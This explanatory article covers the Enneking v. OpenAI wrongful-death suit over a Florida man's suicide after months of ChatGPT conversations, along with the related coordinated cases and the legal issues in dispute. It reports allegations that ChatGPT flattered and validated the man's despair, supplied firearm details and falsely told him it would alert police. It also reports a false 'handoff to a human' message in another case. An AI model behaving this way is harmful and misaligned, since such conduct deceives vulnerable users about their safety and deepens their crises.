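# The Joshua Enneking lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT and suicide

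## Who is suing OpenAI, and where the case stands

*Enneking v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit in the California state courts over the death of Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His mother, Karen Enneking, sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 6, 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT helped her son plan his death and that OpenAI alerted no one when he described the plan. Her case is now one of 33 before a single judge in San Francisco. No court appears to have ruled on her allegations.

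Her lawyers' page on the case, Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, dates the death only to August 2025. The record is also inconsistent about Joshua's age. One passage of a November 2025 court filing gives his age as 32, but another passage and the lawyers' press release give it as 26. The 32 is probably a mistake, since it is the age of a different plaintiff in the same batch of cases.

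Karen Enneking is suing Altman and three OpenAI companies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate case the state brought later, describes what each company does. OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the nonprofit parent that governs the rest. OpenAI OpCo runs ChatGPT and sells the subscriptions, and OpenAI Holdings owns the intellectual property. Florida is suing Altman as well as the companies because, it alleges, he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

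### The model and the terms

OpenAI has changed the language model that writes ChatGPT's replies several times since launching ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the lawsuit, Joshua was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on May 13, 2024. The company has released several newer generations since then, so the case concerns an earlier version of ChatGPT.

One of the two properties of GPT-4o that matter most to the plaintiffs is its memory. From 2024, ChatGPT could save details from a user's conversations and use them to shape its replies in later ones. OpenAI left this feature on by default and advertised it as making the chatbot "more helpful as you chat". The plaintiffs' lawyers say it "stockpiled intimate personal details".

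The other is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when that harms them. Florida cites two analyses as evidence of it. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because "yes" is the right answer to most of what people ask a chatbot. The other analysis is more telling. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the chat logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who is also suing OpenAI, and counted agreement in 86% of the chatbot's messages to Brooks and flattery in 91%. But Brooks is one user, whose conversations had gone badly wrong, and neither analysis covers Joshua's conversations.

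Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025. The lawyers behind the November 2025 cases place it earlier. In a press release, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic".

The Enneking case involves both human review and escalation. Human review means that a person at the company reads a conversation that software has flagged. Escalation means telling someone outside the company, such as the police, a crisis service or a relative, that a user is in danger. A company can review conversations without ever escalating one, or do neither and have the chatbot show a helpline number. Karen Enneking's lawyers allege that ChatGPT's replies had led Joshua to expect escalation to the police if he described an imminent plan, and that there was no human review system behind those replies.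 In the press release, they make a different but compatible allegation, that OpenAI had the technical ability to flag messages for human review and chose not to use it.

### The seven suits of November 6, 2025

Karen Enneking's lawsuit was one of seven that two organisations filed against OpenAI and Altman on the same day. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm founded in 2021, applies product liability law to technology companies. The Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, combines litigation with advocacy. Together they had already brought a wrongful death case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, in October 2024.

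Four of the seven cases concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who survived.

| Person harmed | Age | Home | Who is suing | Harm alleged | County |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | His mother | Death | San Francisco |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | A parent | Death | San Francisco |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | His parents | Death | Los Angeles |
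| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Oregon | His wife | Death | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Wisconsin | Himself | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | San Francisco |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | North Carolina | Herself | Delusions, suicidal thoughts | Los Angeles |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Ontario, Canada | Himself | Delusions | Los Angeles |

None of the seven lived in California, but OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco, which probably explains the choice of courts. According to the lawyers, all seven first used ChatGPT for everyday purposes such as schoolwork, recipes, work or spiritual guidance, and only later came to treat it as a confidant. Amaurie Lacey is the only minor among them, whereas much of the public argument about chatbots and suicide has centred on children. Most of the plaintiffs, including Karen Enneking, therefore cannot rest their case on parental controls or age checks.

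In an earlier case that had already drawn wide attention, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project helped prepare that complaint but has since left the case to another firm, Edelson PC.

The Enneking case number is CGC-25-630809. *Order Re* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court ruling that later grouped the case with similar ones, lists Karen Enneking "individually and as successor-in-interest" to her son. The phrase covers two claims. As an individual, she brings a wrongful death claim, which lets relatives sue for their own loss from a death the defendant allegedly caused. As Joshua's successor, she brings a survival action, a claim over what happened to him before he died that he could have brought himself had he lived. Irwin, Madden and Brooks are alive and sue for their own injuries.

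### One judge for all the cases

On November 14, 2025, eight days after filing seven cases in two counties, the lawyers asked for a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts similar lawsuits from different courts before one judge. They wanted it to cover those seven cases and the Raine case. Without it, several judges could have given different answers to the same new legal questions.

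Under California's Code of Civil Procedure, the test for coordinating cases is whether they share a question of fact or law, and whether having one judge hear them "will promote the ends of justice". The lawyers argued that the eight cases clearly met it. All had essentially the same defendants and involved the same version of the same product, and all the alleged harms dated from April 2025 or later. OpenAI had not yet filed an answer in any of them and nobody had begun exchanging evidence, so no work would have to be repeated. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and saw no reason to do so eight times. They also pointed to a 1992 appeal over some 600 breast implant cases, which look much less uniform than the ChatGPT cases. The trial court had refused coordination because the products, the makers and the injuries all differed, and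 the appeal court overruled it.

The coordinated cases share the stage before trial, when the judge decides which legal theories may go forward and which documents OpenAI must hand over. A ruling on a common question at that stage could help or defeat many of the cases at once. Unlike claims in a class action, the cases remain separate, and Karen Enneking still has to prove what happened to her own son. Under the 1992 decision, coordinated cases need not go to trial together or even in the same place.

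OpenAI supported the request, but other plaintiffs, the Raine family and First County Bank, opposed it. The bank is the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate alleges ChatGPT intensified the son's "paranoid delusions" and is suing OpenAI and its business partner, Microsoft. Edelson PC represents both the Raines and the bank. The court's order records their opposition but not their reasons. One reason may have been delay, since the Raines had sued first and had the most to lose from waiting for everyone else.

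Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on January 30, 2026, and granted it on February 3. By then four more cases had been added, including the bank's, bringing the total to twelve. Murphy left out a thirteenth because the court had no indication that the lawyers in that case had given proper notice. The group became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The cases came from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties and are now coordinated in San Francisco, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* confirms.

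Murphy also stayed (paused) all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file motions about evidence or press a challenge to the complaints. The only exception was that parties who had already begun exchanging evidence still had to discuss their disagreements in good faith. Murphy's order made OpenAI's own motion for a stay, due for a hearing on February 19, unnecessary. Karen Enneking's case therefore stopped three months after she sued, before any judge had considered its merits.

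### The position in late 2026

The permanent judge is Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court. In early August 2026, Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The team has four co-lead lawyers, one liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. Two sets of plaintiffs had originally opposed coordination, and Schulman warned the team to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" or he would restructure it.

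The group keeps growing. Tech Justice Law and its partner firms filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. When it announced the Habib case and two of the others, Tech Justice Law (2026) said it expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. By December 1 the total had reached 33, nearly three times the number in Murphy's order, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The added cases don't make any one case stronger, but they make each shared ruling more consequential and may well slow the whole group down.

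As of that date, there appears to be no ruling on whether the Enneking complaint is legally sound or whether its allegations are true, and no trial date or settlement. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, also published on December 1 by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, described the families as still "learning whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible". One question for the court is whether ChatGPT counts as a product, which OpenAI disputes.

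The closest thing to a result so far is in a case outside the group, brought against OpenAI by the estate of Suzanne Adams's son. OpenAI failed in an early attempt to stop it, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That is mildly encouraging for the other plaintiffs, but it means only that the estate's case may continue, and a decision in that case does not settle anything in Karen Enneking's.

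### Florida's suit

Florida, Joshua's home state, took up his story when it sued five OpenAI companies and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026. The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026) described Florida as the first state to sue the company. Florida relies on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and argues that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. It wants the court to stop the alleged practices and hold Altman personally liable. The state is suing as a regulator on behalf of the public, separately from Karen Enneking's claim for her family's losses.

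Attorney General James Uthmeier cited Joshua's death as one of the reasons for suing. He said that OpenAI "never alerted authorities of Joshua's imminent and specific plans" and that ChatGPT kept engaging with Joshua even though he often discussed suicide.

Florida's complaint mentions Joshua briefly, in paragraph 99, in a list of six cases under the heading of ChatGPT "fueling violence". Four are attacks on other people, and two are the suicides of Joshua and Zane Shamblin. The state alleges that ChatGPT "manipulated Joshua Enneking into his suicide" and that the promised escalation never came, citing only his mother's complaint. Florida pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", the usual legal formula for things that a party believes but does not know at first hand. The state's suit therefore gives the family's account a powerful backer and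 a much larger audience, but it adds no independent evidence about Joshua.

On October 14, 2026, eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about ChatGPT's safety.

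## The family's case against OpenAI

Karen Enneking's case rests largely on her son's conversations with ChatGPT. Her complaint quotes excerpts chosen by her lawyers, and the complete logs may give a different impression. Florida's account of Joshua cites thirteen paragraphs of her complaint to represent months of messages.

### The months of conversation

Joshua first used ChatGPT for everyday purposes, but allegedly began writing to it about suicide. Tech Justice Law alleges that over the following months ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that he had no other way out. According to TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis*, the complaint describes Joshua pleading for help and ChatGPT responding by validating his despair. ChatGPT later allegedly gave him detailed information about a firearm.

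A question about a firearm is a warning sign when it comes from someone who has been discussing suicide for months, even if it may mean nothing from a stranger. Because of ChatGPT's memory feature, the family can argue that the chatbot had the context it needed to treat the question as dangerous.

The lawyers' summary mentions no refusals by ChatGPT and no suggestion that Joshua call a crisis line, but a plaintiff's lawyers have little reason to dwell on these, so the omission isn't evidence that there were none. If ChatGPT refused at first and then complied, that could even help the family. The Florida Attorney General cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as teenagers and ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning followed by a detailed, personalised plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. If the same pattern appears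 in Joshua's logs, it would suggest that ChatGPT could detect the danger and continued anyway. Consistent refusals, or repeated advice to call someone, would help OpenAI.

Florida quotes a reply from the complaint in which ChatGPT allegedly called Joshua "a pathetic excuse for a human being". An insult like this can be sycophantic, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes will also agree with his contempt for himself. Attorney General Uthmeier reads it that way, saying in a post quoted in Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others* that ChatGPT "affirmed Joshua's lack of self-worth". However, Florida doesn't quote the message that came before the insult, and Joshua may have asked for it. If he did, it was still a terrible reply to send to a suicidal man, but the fault would lie in ChatGPT doing what he asked, and the family would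 have a harder time presenting it as manipulation.

The lawyers have also used a label that doesn't seem to fit Joshua. Their petition to coordinate the cases, in the San Francisco Superior Court file, attributes his death to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", and uses the same words for all five people who died. Yet neither Tech Justice Law's summary of his case nor Florida's account mentions a delusion. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) applies the label to all seven suits in its title, but its text links delusional disorders only to the survivors. The petition also lists a wrongful death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive. The lawyers were probably filling in a template. The family's case, as the lawyers summarise it, depends on Joshua having been suicidal and ChatGPT having made things worse, not on his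 having lost touch with reality.

### The last day

Joshua allegedly asked ChatGPT what kinds of messages would lead to human review. ChatGPT answered that it would alert the authorities if a user communicated "imminent plans" with "specifics", according to the complaint as reported by Daily Citizen, which belongs to the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family. Tech Justice Law also says ChatGPT told him such a conversation would go to the police.

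On the day of his death, according to the family's lawyers, Joshua spent hours describing to ChatGPT what he was about to do, and sent an update each time he completed a step. ChatGPT did not alert anyone, and no one came.

Joshua had asked about human review, but ChatGPT reportedly confused this with escalation and promised the latter. If the family's account is right, he had reason to expect that a person would read his messages and that the police would then come.

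Tech Justice Law calls his messages "a clear cry for help", reasoning that Joshua believed he knew what would bring help and then did it for hours. Someone who wanted to be left alone, and who thought specifics would bring the police, would have kept the specifics to himself. This is a strong argument, but it is an inference about his state of mind, and it depends heavily on when he asked the question. If he asked that same day, the connection is hard to deny. If he asked months earlier, he may have forgotten the answer or stopped believing it. He may also have asked to learn what to avoid, then changed his mind later. Or he may have described each step simply because he was used to telling ChatGPT everything. That would hardly clear OpenAI, since the family also blames the company for making ChatGPT into a confidant.

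The family's other conclusion, that the answer about escalation was false, doesn't depend on guessing what Joshua wanted. The lawyers say that the chatbot "had generated a lie", though "lie" is a loose word here. A language model produces text that is likely to fit the conversation, and it can confidently describe its maker's procedures whether or not the description is true. The family argues that OpenAI supplied a product that gave a suicidal user a false assurance about his safety, and this argument doesn't require showing that ChatGPT meant to deceive anyone. The assurance could have harmed Joshua if he waited for help that wasn't coming when he might have called someone who would have come.

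If the account is accurate, the events of that day show that the assurance failed for Joshua. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI had no human review system at all, and the family will need evidence from inside the company to prove that.

The parents of Zane Shamblin make a similar allegation in their own suit. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) summarises it as a false "handoff to a human" message, after which ChatGPT continued the conversation. Shamblin's message announced that a person was taking over, whereas Enneking's described a procedure. Still, two false assurances of human help would be harder to dismiss as a fluke than one. The same legal team brought both allegations, and neither has been proven.

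### What the family says was wrong with GPT-4o

The lawyers blame all this on decisions OpenAI made when designing GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), a parallel complaint by one of the survivors, describes the harm as the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". The lawyers say much the same about Joshua's death.

The coordination petition lists the choices they have in mind:

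- a memory that kept personal details from earlier conversations;
- a human-like manner that conveyed empathy;
- sycophancy, which mirrored and affirmed the user's emotions;
- a tendency to keep the conversation going, for example with follow-up questions;
- constant availability, which could let the chatbot take the place of other people.

Most of these features have ordinary uses. Memory saves a user from repeating himself, and a friendly tone makes software pleasant to use. The family's argument is stronger when the features are considered together. A suicidal person can talk at any hour to something that remembers his troubles, sounds as if it cares, agrees with him and gives him a reason to write again. He then has less reason to talk to a friend or relative, who might disagree with him or call for help. Matthew Bergman, the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said in the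 Tech Justice Law Project press release that OpenAI had designed the product "to blur the line between tool and companion" in order to increase engagement and market share.

The petition also alleges that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress and fails to build on moments when a user expresses doubt about a dangerous idea. If Joshua was hoping for rescue on his last day, he was expressing that kind of doubt.

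Outside evidence for the claim about dependency is limited. Florida cites a four-week study of ChatGPT users by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, which found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. That fits the family's account, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots more. The study therefore doesn't show that the chatbot made people lonely, and it can't show what happened to Joshua.

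Tech Justice Law also alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman rushed GPT-4o to market "while bypassing meaningful safety testing". They allegedly preferred to release powerful products and learn from what happened to the public. *OpenAI inundated with suits accusing ChatGPT of assisting suicide* (So, 2025) reported that, according to the suits, internal warnings had described the model as sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. If the family can produce those warnings, they would be some of its best evidence, because they would show that the company knew of the risk.

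Joshua died 15 months after GPT-4o's release, and the alleged harms in the other original cases also came almost a year or more after it. Poor testing before the launch could still have left a fault in place, but the delay means a later update may have mattered more. The family will therefore need to know what OpenAI changed in the meantime and how it tested those changes.

### The legal claims

Karen Enneking has to show that her account is more likely true than not, the usual standard in a civil case. For the claims about Joshua's death, she must also show that OpenAI's product or conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing it, though it need not have been the only cause. Her lawyers rely on California law, although Joshua lived in Florida.

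#### Design defect

Strict product liability makes a company liable for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. The California Supreme Court set out two tests for defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff needs to satisfy only one.

Under the first, the product must have been less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The family can say that no ordinary user expects a chatbot to encourage suicide, or to promise an alert that never goes out.

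The second test weighs risks against benefits. The family must show that the design was a substantial factor in the death. OpenAI would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. A safer version of ChatGPT might have ended conversations like Joshua's or passed them to a person. This test suits the family well because the burden of justifying the design would fall on OpenAI, which holds most of the information about the alternatives.

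#### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The family must show that:

- experts knew of the risk, or could have known of it, when OpenAI distributed the product;
- the risk was a substantial danger in foreseeable use;
- ordinary users would not have recognised it;
- OpenAI gave no adequate warning, and this contributed to the death.

The alleged internal warnings are relevant to the first point. TechRepublic reports an allegation relevant to the last point, that OpenAI failed to warn users about possible effects on their mental health.

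The hard part for the family is showing that a warning would have changed anything. A general notice that chatbots can be bad for mental health might not have stopped a man who was already suicidal. A plain statement that ChatGPT could not call for help would have been more likely to stop him, because it would have corrected the belief that the family says Joshua acted on.

#### Negligent design and negligent failure to warn

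The two negligence claims raise many of the same issues but focus on OpenAI's conduct. They depend on whether a reasonably careful company would have designed GPT-4o this way or released it without a warning. For the warning claim, the family must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger, that users would not have realised it, and that a reasonable company would have warned them.

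The allegations about testing matter most to the negligence claims. Evidence that managers overrode their own safety staff could decide a negligence claim, whereas strict liability doesn't require proof of haste or carelessness. The family doesn't yet have OpenAI's internal records, so the negligence claims depend heavily on the documents and testimony it can get before trial. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims would probably fail, but a negligence claim could survive.

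#### Negligence per se

This argument relies on a criminal law for its standard of care. Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide. Under the state's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

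The last two points look easy in a suicide case. For the breach, the family relies on the replies that allegedly affirmed Joshua's despair, the information about a firearm, and ChatGPT's continued engagement during his last hours. The difficulty is proving that OpenAI or Altman acted "deliberately", since careless design isn't enough. Otherwise, the family must persuade the court to treat ChatGPT's replies as the company's own acts.

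The lawyers make this argument for all four deaths in their November 2025 cases. They add the state's manslaughter law only for Shamblin. Tech Justice Law's summary of the Enneking case lists aiding and encouraging suicide as a separate claim, while the petition treats it as part of negligence. The difference could matter, because a separate claim would need its own legal basis. Neither version is among the seven claims on the title page of *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a later Tech Justice Law Project case about a death. This suggests that the lawyers don't regard the argument as essential, though they may have had reasons specific to that case.

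#### Unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the family could offer the false assurance about escalation as an obvious example. The alleged shortcuts in testing fit better under "unfair", and the alleged breach of section 401(a) under "unlawful".

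A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice. A death alone doesn't meet that requirement, so the family must show a financial loss, such as a subscription fee. A court can order a company to stop the practice and return money it took, but the law doesn't provide compensation for injuries.

#### Wrongful death and survival

These two claims determine whose losses can be compensated. Both require the family to first prove, through a product liability or negligence claim, that OpenAI did something wrong.

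In California, a parent can generally bring a wrongful death claim if the dead person left no spouse or children. Karen Enneking can seek compensation for the loss of her son's love, company and support, but not for her grief.

In the survival action, she can seek compensation for Joshua's own pain and suffering before he died, which California law allows because of when she filed the suit. The conversations are evidence of what caused his death, and the distress they allegedly caused is also part of the injury. If he spent his last hours waiting for someone to come, the claim can include his suffering during those hours.

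### What the family wants

The suit asks for money and for court orders that would change how OpenAI operates. Tech Justice Law says the suit also aims to establish that AI companies are responsible for the harm their products cause.

The largest awards in cases like this can come from punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them in a survival action but not for wrongful death. To win them, the family must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than applies to the rest of the case. Proof that OpenAI ignored warnings from its own staff would help the family do this far more than proof that ChatGPT gave bad answers.

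The Brooks complaint asks the court to order "reasonable safeguards for consumers across all AI products, especially, ChatGPT". A court could impose safeguards only on the defendants, so the order would affect other AI companies only indirectly. An order limited to GPT-4o would achieve little, because that model is now several generations old. To win an order that protects current users, the family would have to show that the problems it blames for Joshua's death persist in the versions of ChatGPT they use.

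## OpenAI's defence and the legal questions in dispute

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on Joshua Enneking in particular. When the seven suits were filed in November 2025, the company called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. A note in OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the company was still reviewing "new legal filings" on November 25. The following February, after the court had grouped the cases, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked the public to "reserve judgment", arguing that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is true of most lawsuits, but it doesn't answer any particular allegation.

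The best guide to OpenAI's defences is the formal response, or answer, that it filed to the Raine family's complaint on November 25, 2025. That case concerns a 16-year-old with a different history and different conversations, so the answer's factual claims don't apply to Joshua, but OpenAI will probably reuse its legal arguments. Karen Enneking's lawyers wrote in their coordination petition, in the San Francisco Superior Court file, that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all eight original cases.

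In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The company blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to a Guardian report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

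OpenAI's lawyers could build a strong case from several arguments. Suicide usually has several causes, and Joshua may have been in danger long before he wrote to ChatGPT about it. He was an adult, free to discuss death with whomever he liked. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and treating every dark conversation as an emergency would send police to many people who were in no danger. It might also stop others from talking about their feelings at all. If chatbot companies should have to call for help, legislators can decide when, and with what privacy protections, rather than leave a jury to make the rule after a death. These arguments are serious against liability for failing to alert anyone, but much weaker against the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Joshua to die.

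### Did ChatGPT cause the death?

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide because they see it as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. Under the rule a California appeal court set out in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a defendant who was merely negligent can generally be liable only if the negligence produced a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to die. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, it is enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

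Under this rule, OpenAI can use the family's account of Joshua's last day to argue that a man who acts step by step over several hours, and is still open to rescue, has not lost control of himself. But the same account helps the family show that an intervention might have saved Joshua.

The family can also argue that an act doesn't break the chain of causation if it is the danger the defendant had a duty to guard against. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone can't escape liability by arguing that the patient chose to die. This argument works only if OpenAI had a duty to guard against suicide, so the dispute over causation partly depends on the dispute over duty. It is also unsettled how far the older negligence rule applies to a strict liability claim about a defective product.

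Earlier mental illness would not by itself defeat the case, because a defendant is generally liable for harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. The illness would matter if it showed that Joshua would have died at about the same time whatever ChatGPT wrote. Medical records, messages to friends and relatives, and evidence of any earlier crisis would be relevant to that question.

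The full chat logs are likely to matter most. OpenAI accused the Raines of quoting "selective portions" of Adam's chats and gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17, 2025, the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. In Joshua's case, the logs should show whether his plans became firmer after ChatGPT's replies or were already settled, and how often the chatbot urged him to seek help. Even frequent referrals would help OpenAI less if harmful replies followed them. The times of the last messages could show whether anyone would have had time to reach him.

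### Did OpenAI have a duty to prevent it?

The California Supreme Court's leading decision on the duty to prevent suicide is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, 24, died by suicide after receiving counselling from pastors at his church. His parents argued the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist, but the court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no such duty. Earlier decisions had imposed a duty to prevent suicide on hospitals, which control their patients' surroundings. The pastors had no comparable control over Nally, and the court said knowing about a danger was not enough to create a duty. It also worried that liability would discourage people from offering informal counselling.

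OpenAI could also cite *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), in which a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient. If a psychiatrist treating the patient had no such duty, it is hard to see why a software company would have had to warn Joshua's family.

OpenAI has already denied a duty to warn in a case about violence against others, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue against Karen Enneking that it could not have known, since her son allegedly typed out his plan for hours. The company could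 still reply that a message reaching its servers does not mean anyone there knew what it said.

The family's best answer to *Nally* is that a product maker's duty comes from selling the product. The pastors were accused of failing to refer Nally to someone else, whereas Karen Enneking alleges that OpenAI built a product that made her son's condition worse. California generally requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to create a danger. Under that view, OpenAI could owe a duty to design ChatGPT so that it doesn't encourage suicide, even if it had no duty to call the police.

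The alleged promise of escalation connects the two. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a person with no duty to rescue a stranger can acquire one by undertaking to help, if the stranger relies on the undertaking or it increases the danger. Karen Enneking's lawyers do not list this claim for her case, but it appears on the title page of Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a later suit. The facts alleged about Joshua fit the claim unusually well, and her lawyers could ask to add it.

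OpenAI would probably respond that a sentence generated by a language model is not a promise by the company. The dispute would then depend largely on whether Joshua relied on ChatGPT's assurance and whether OpenAI's systems flagged his messages at the time. Evidence that the company knew ChatGPT was giving users false accounts of its safety procedures would be especially damaging to OpenAI's defence.

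### Is ChatGPT a product?

The closest ruling about a chatbot is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed, including the product liability claims. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her decision.

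Conway distinguished defects in the app from the ideas and expressions in it. Courts don't generally treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), for example, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. It held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the information in it, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different.

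ChatGPT is difficult to fit into this scheme because its design determines what it writes. A complaint about memory, sycophancy or the lack of a crisis alert sounds like one about design, but a complaint that one reply contained dangerous information sounds more like an objection to the contents of a book. The family will therefore want to show that the replies to Joshua were typical results of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. Internal tests that produced similar replies would be strong evidence of that.

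Rulings by California's own trial courts are less helpful to the family on this point. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled in a large group of social media cases that the platforms were not products, but she let the plaintiffs pursue negligence. The following month, a federal judge handling similar cases examined each feature separately and treated some as products. None of these decisions binds Judge Schulman. If he follows Kuhl, Karen Enneking would probably have to rely on negligence instead of strict liability.

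### Are its replies protected speech?

The First Amendment can protect speech from damages claims as well as from government censorship. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the Constitution protected the songs, which did not incite immediate suicide.

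Character.AI relied on this line of cases to argue that the First Amendment protects "allegedly harmful speech, including speech allegedly resulting in suicide", as Futurism reported. Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, so the argument could return. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025) described her as rejecting the defence "at least for now". Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, went further than the ruling and argued that the outputs are not protected because they lack the human intention that expression requires.

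The argument has since come up in *Gavalas v. Google*, a federal case in California that resembles Karen Enneking's more closely. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reported that Jonathan Gavalas, 36, of Florida, died after two months of conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father is suing Google. In June 2026 the plaintiffs told the judge that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

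Karen Enneking doesn't need to show that ChatGPT's output isn't speech. Even if it is, it doesn't automatically have constitutional protection, as law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Someone else quoted in the article argued that creators shouldn't have to fear a jury because a tiny fraction of their audience behaves harmfully. That concern makes sense for a song or a film, which reaches everyone in the same form, but ChatGPT wrote its replies for Joshua alone, allegedly after he had disclosed his plan. The *McCollum* court stressed that Osbourne had not interacted with a particular listener or urged him to act in "real time". A chatbot does interact in real time, so the decision may help the family more than its result suggests.

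### Does Section 230 apply?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from someone else, which is the main reason people usually can't sue a social network over what its users post. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT draws on text written by others and responds to what its users type. But the law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. OpenAI trained the model that composed the replies, so Section 230 looks like one of its weaker defences.

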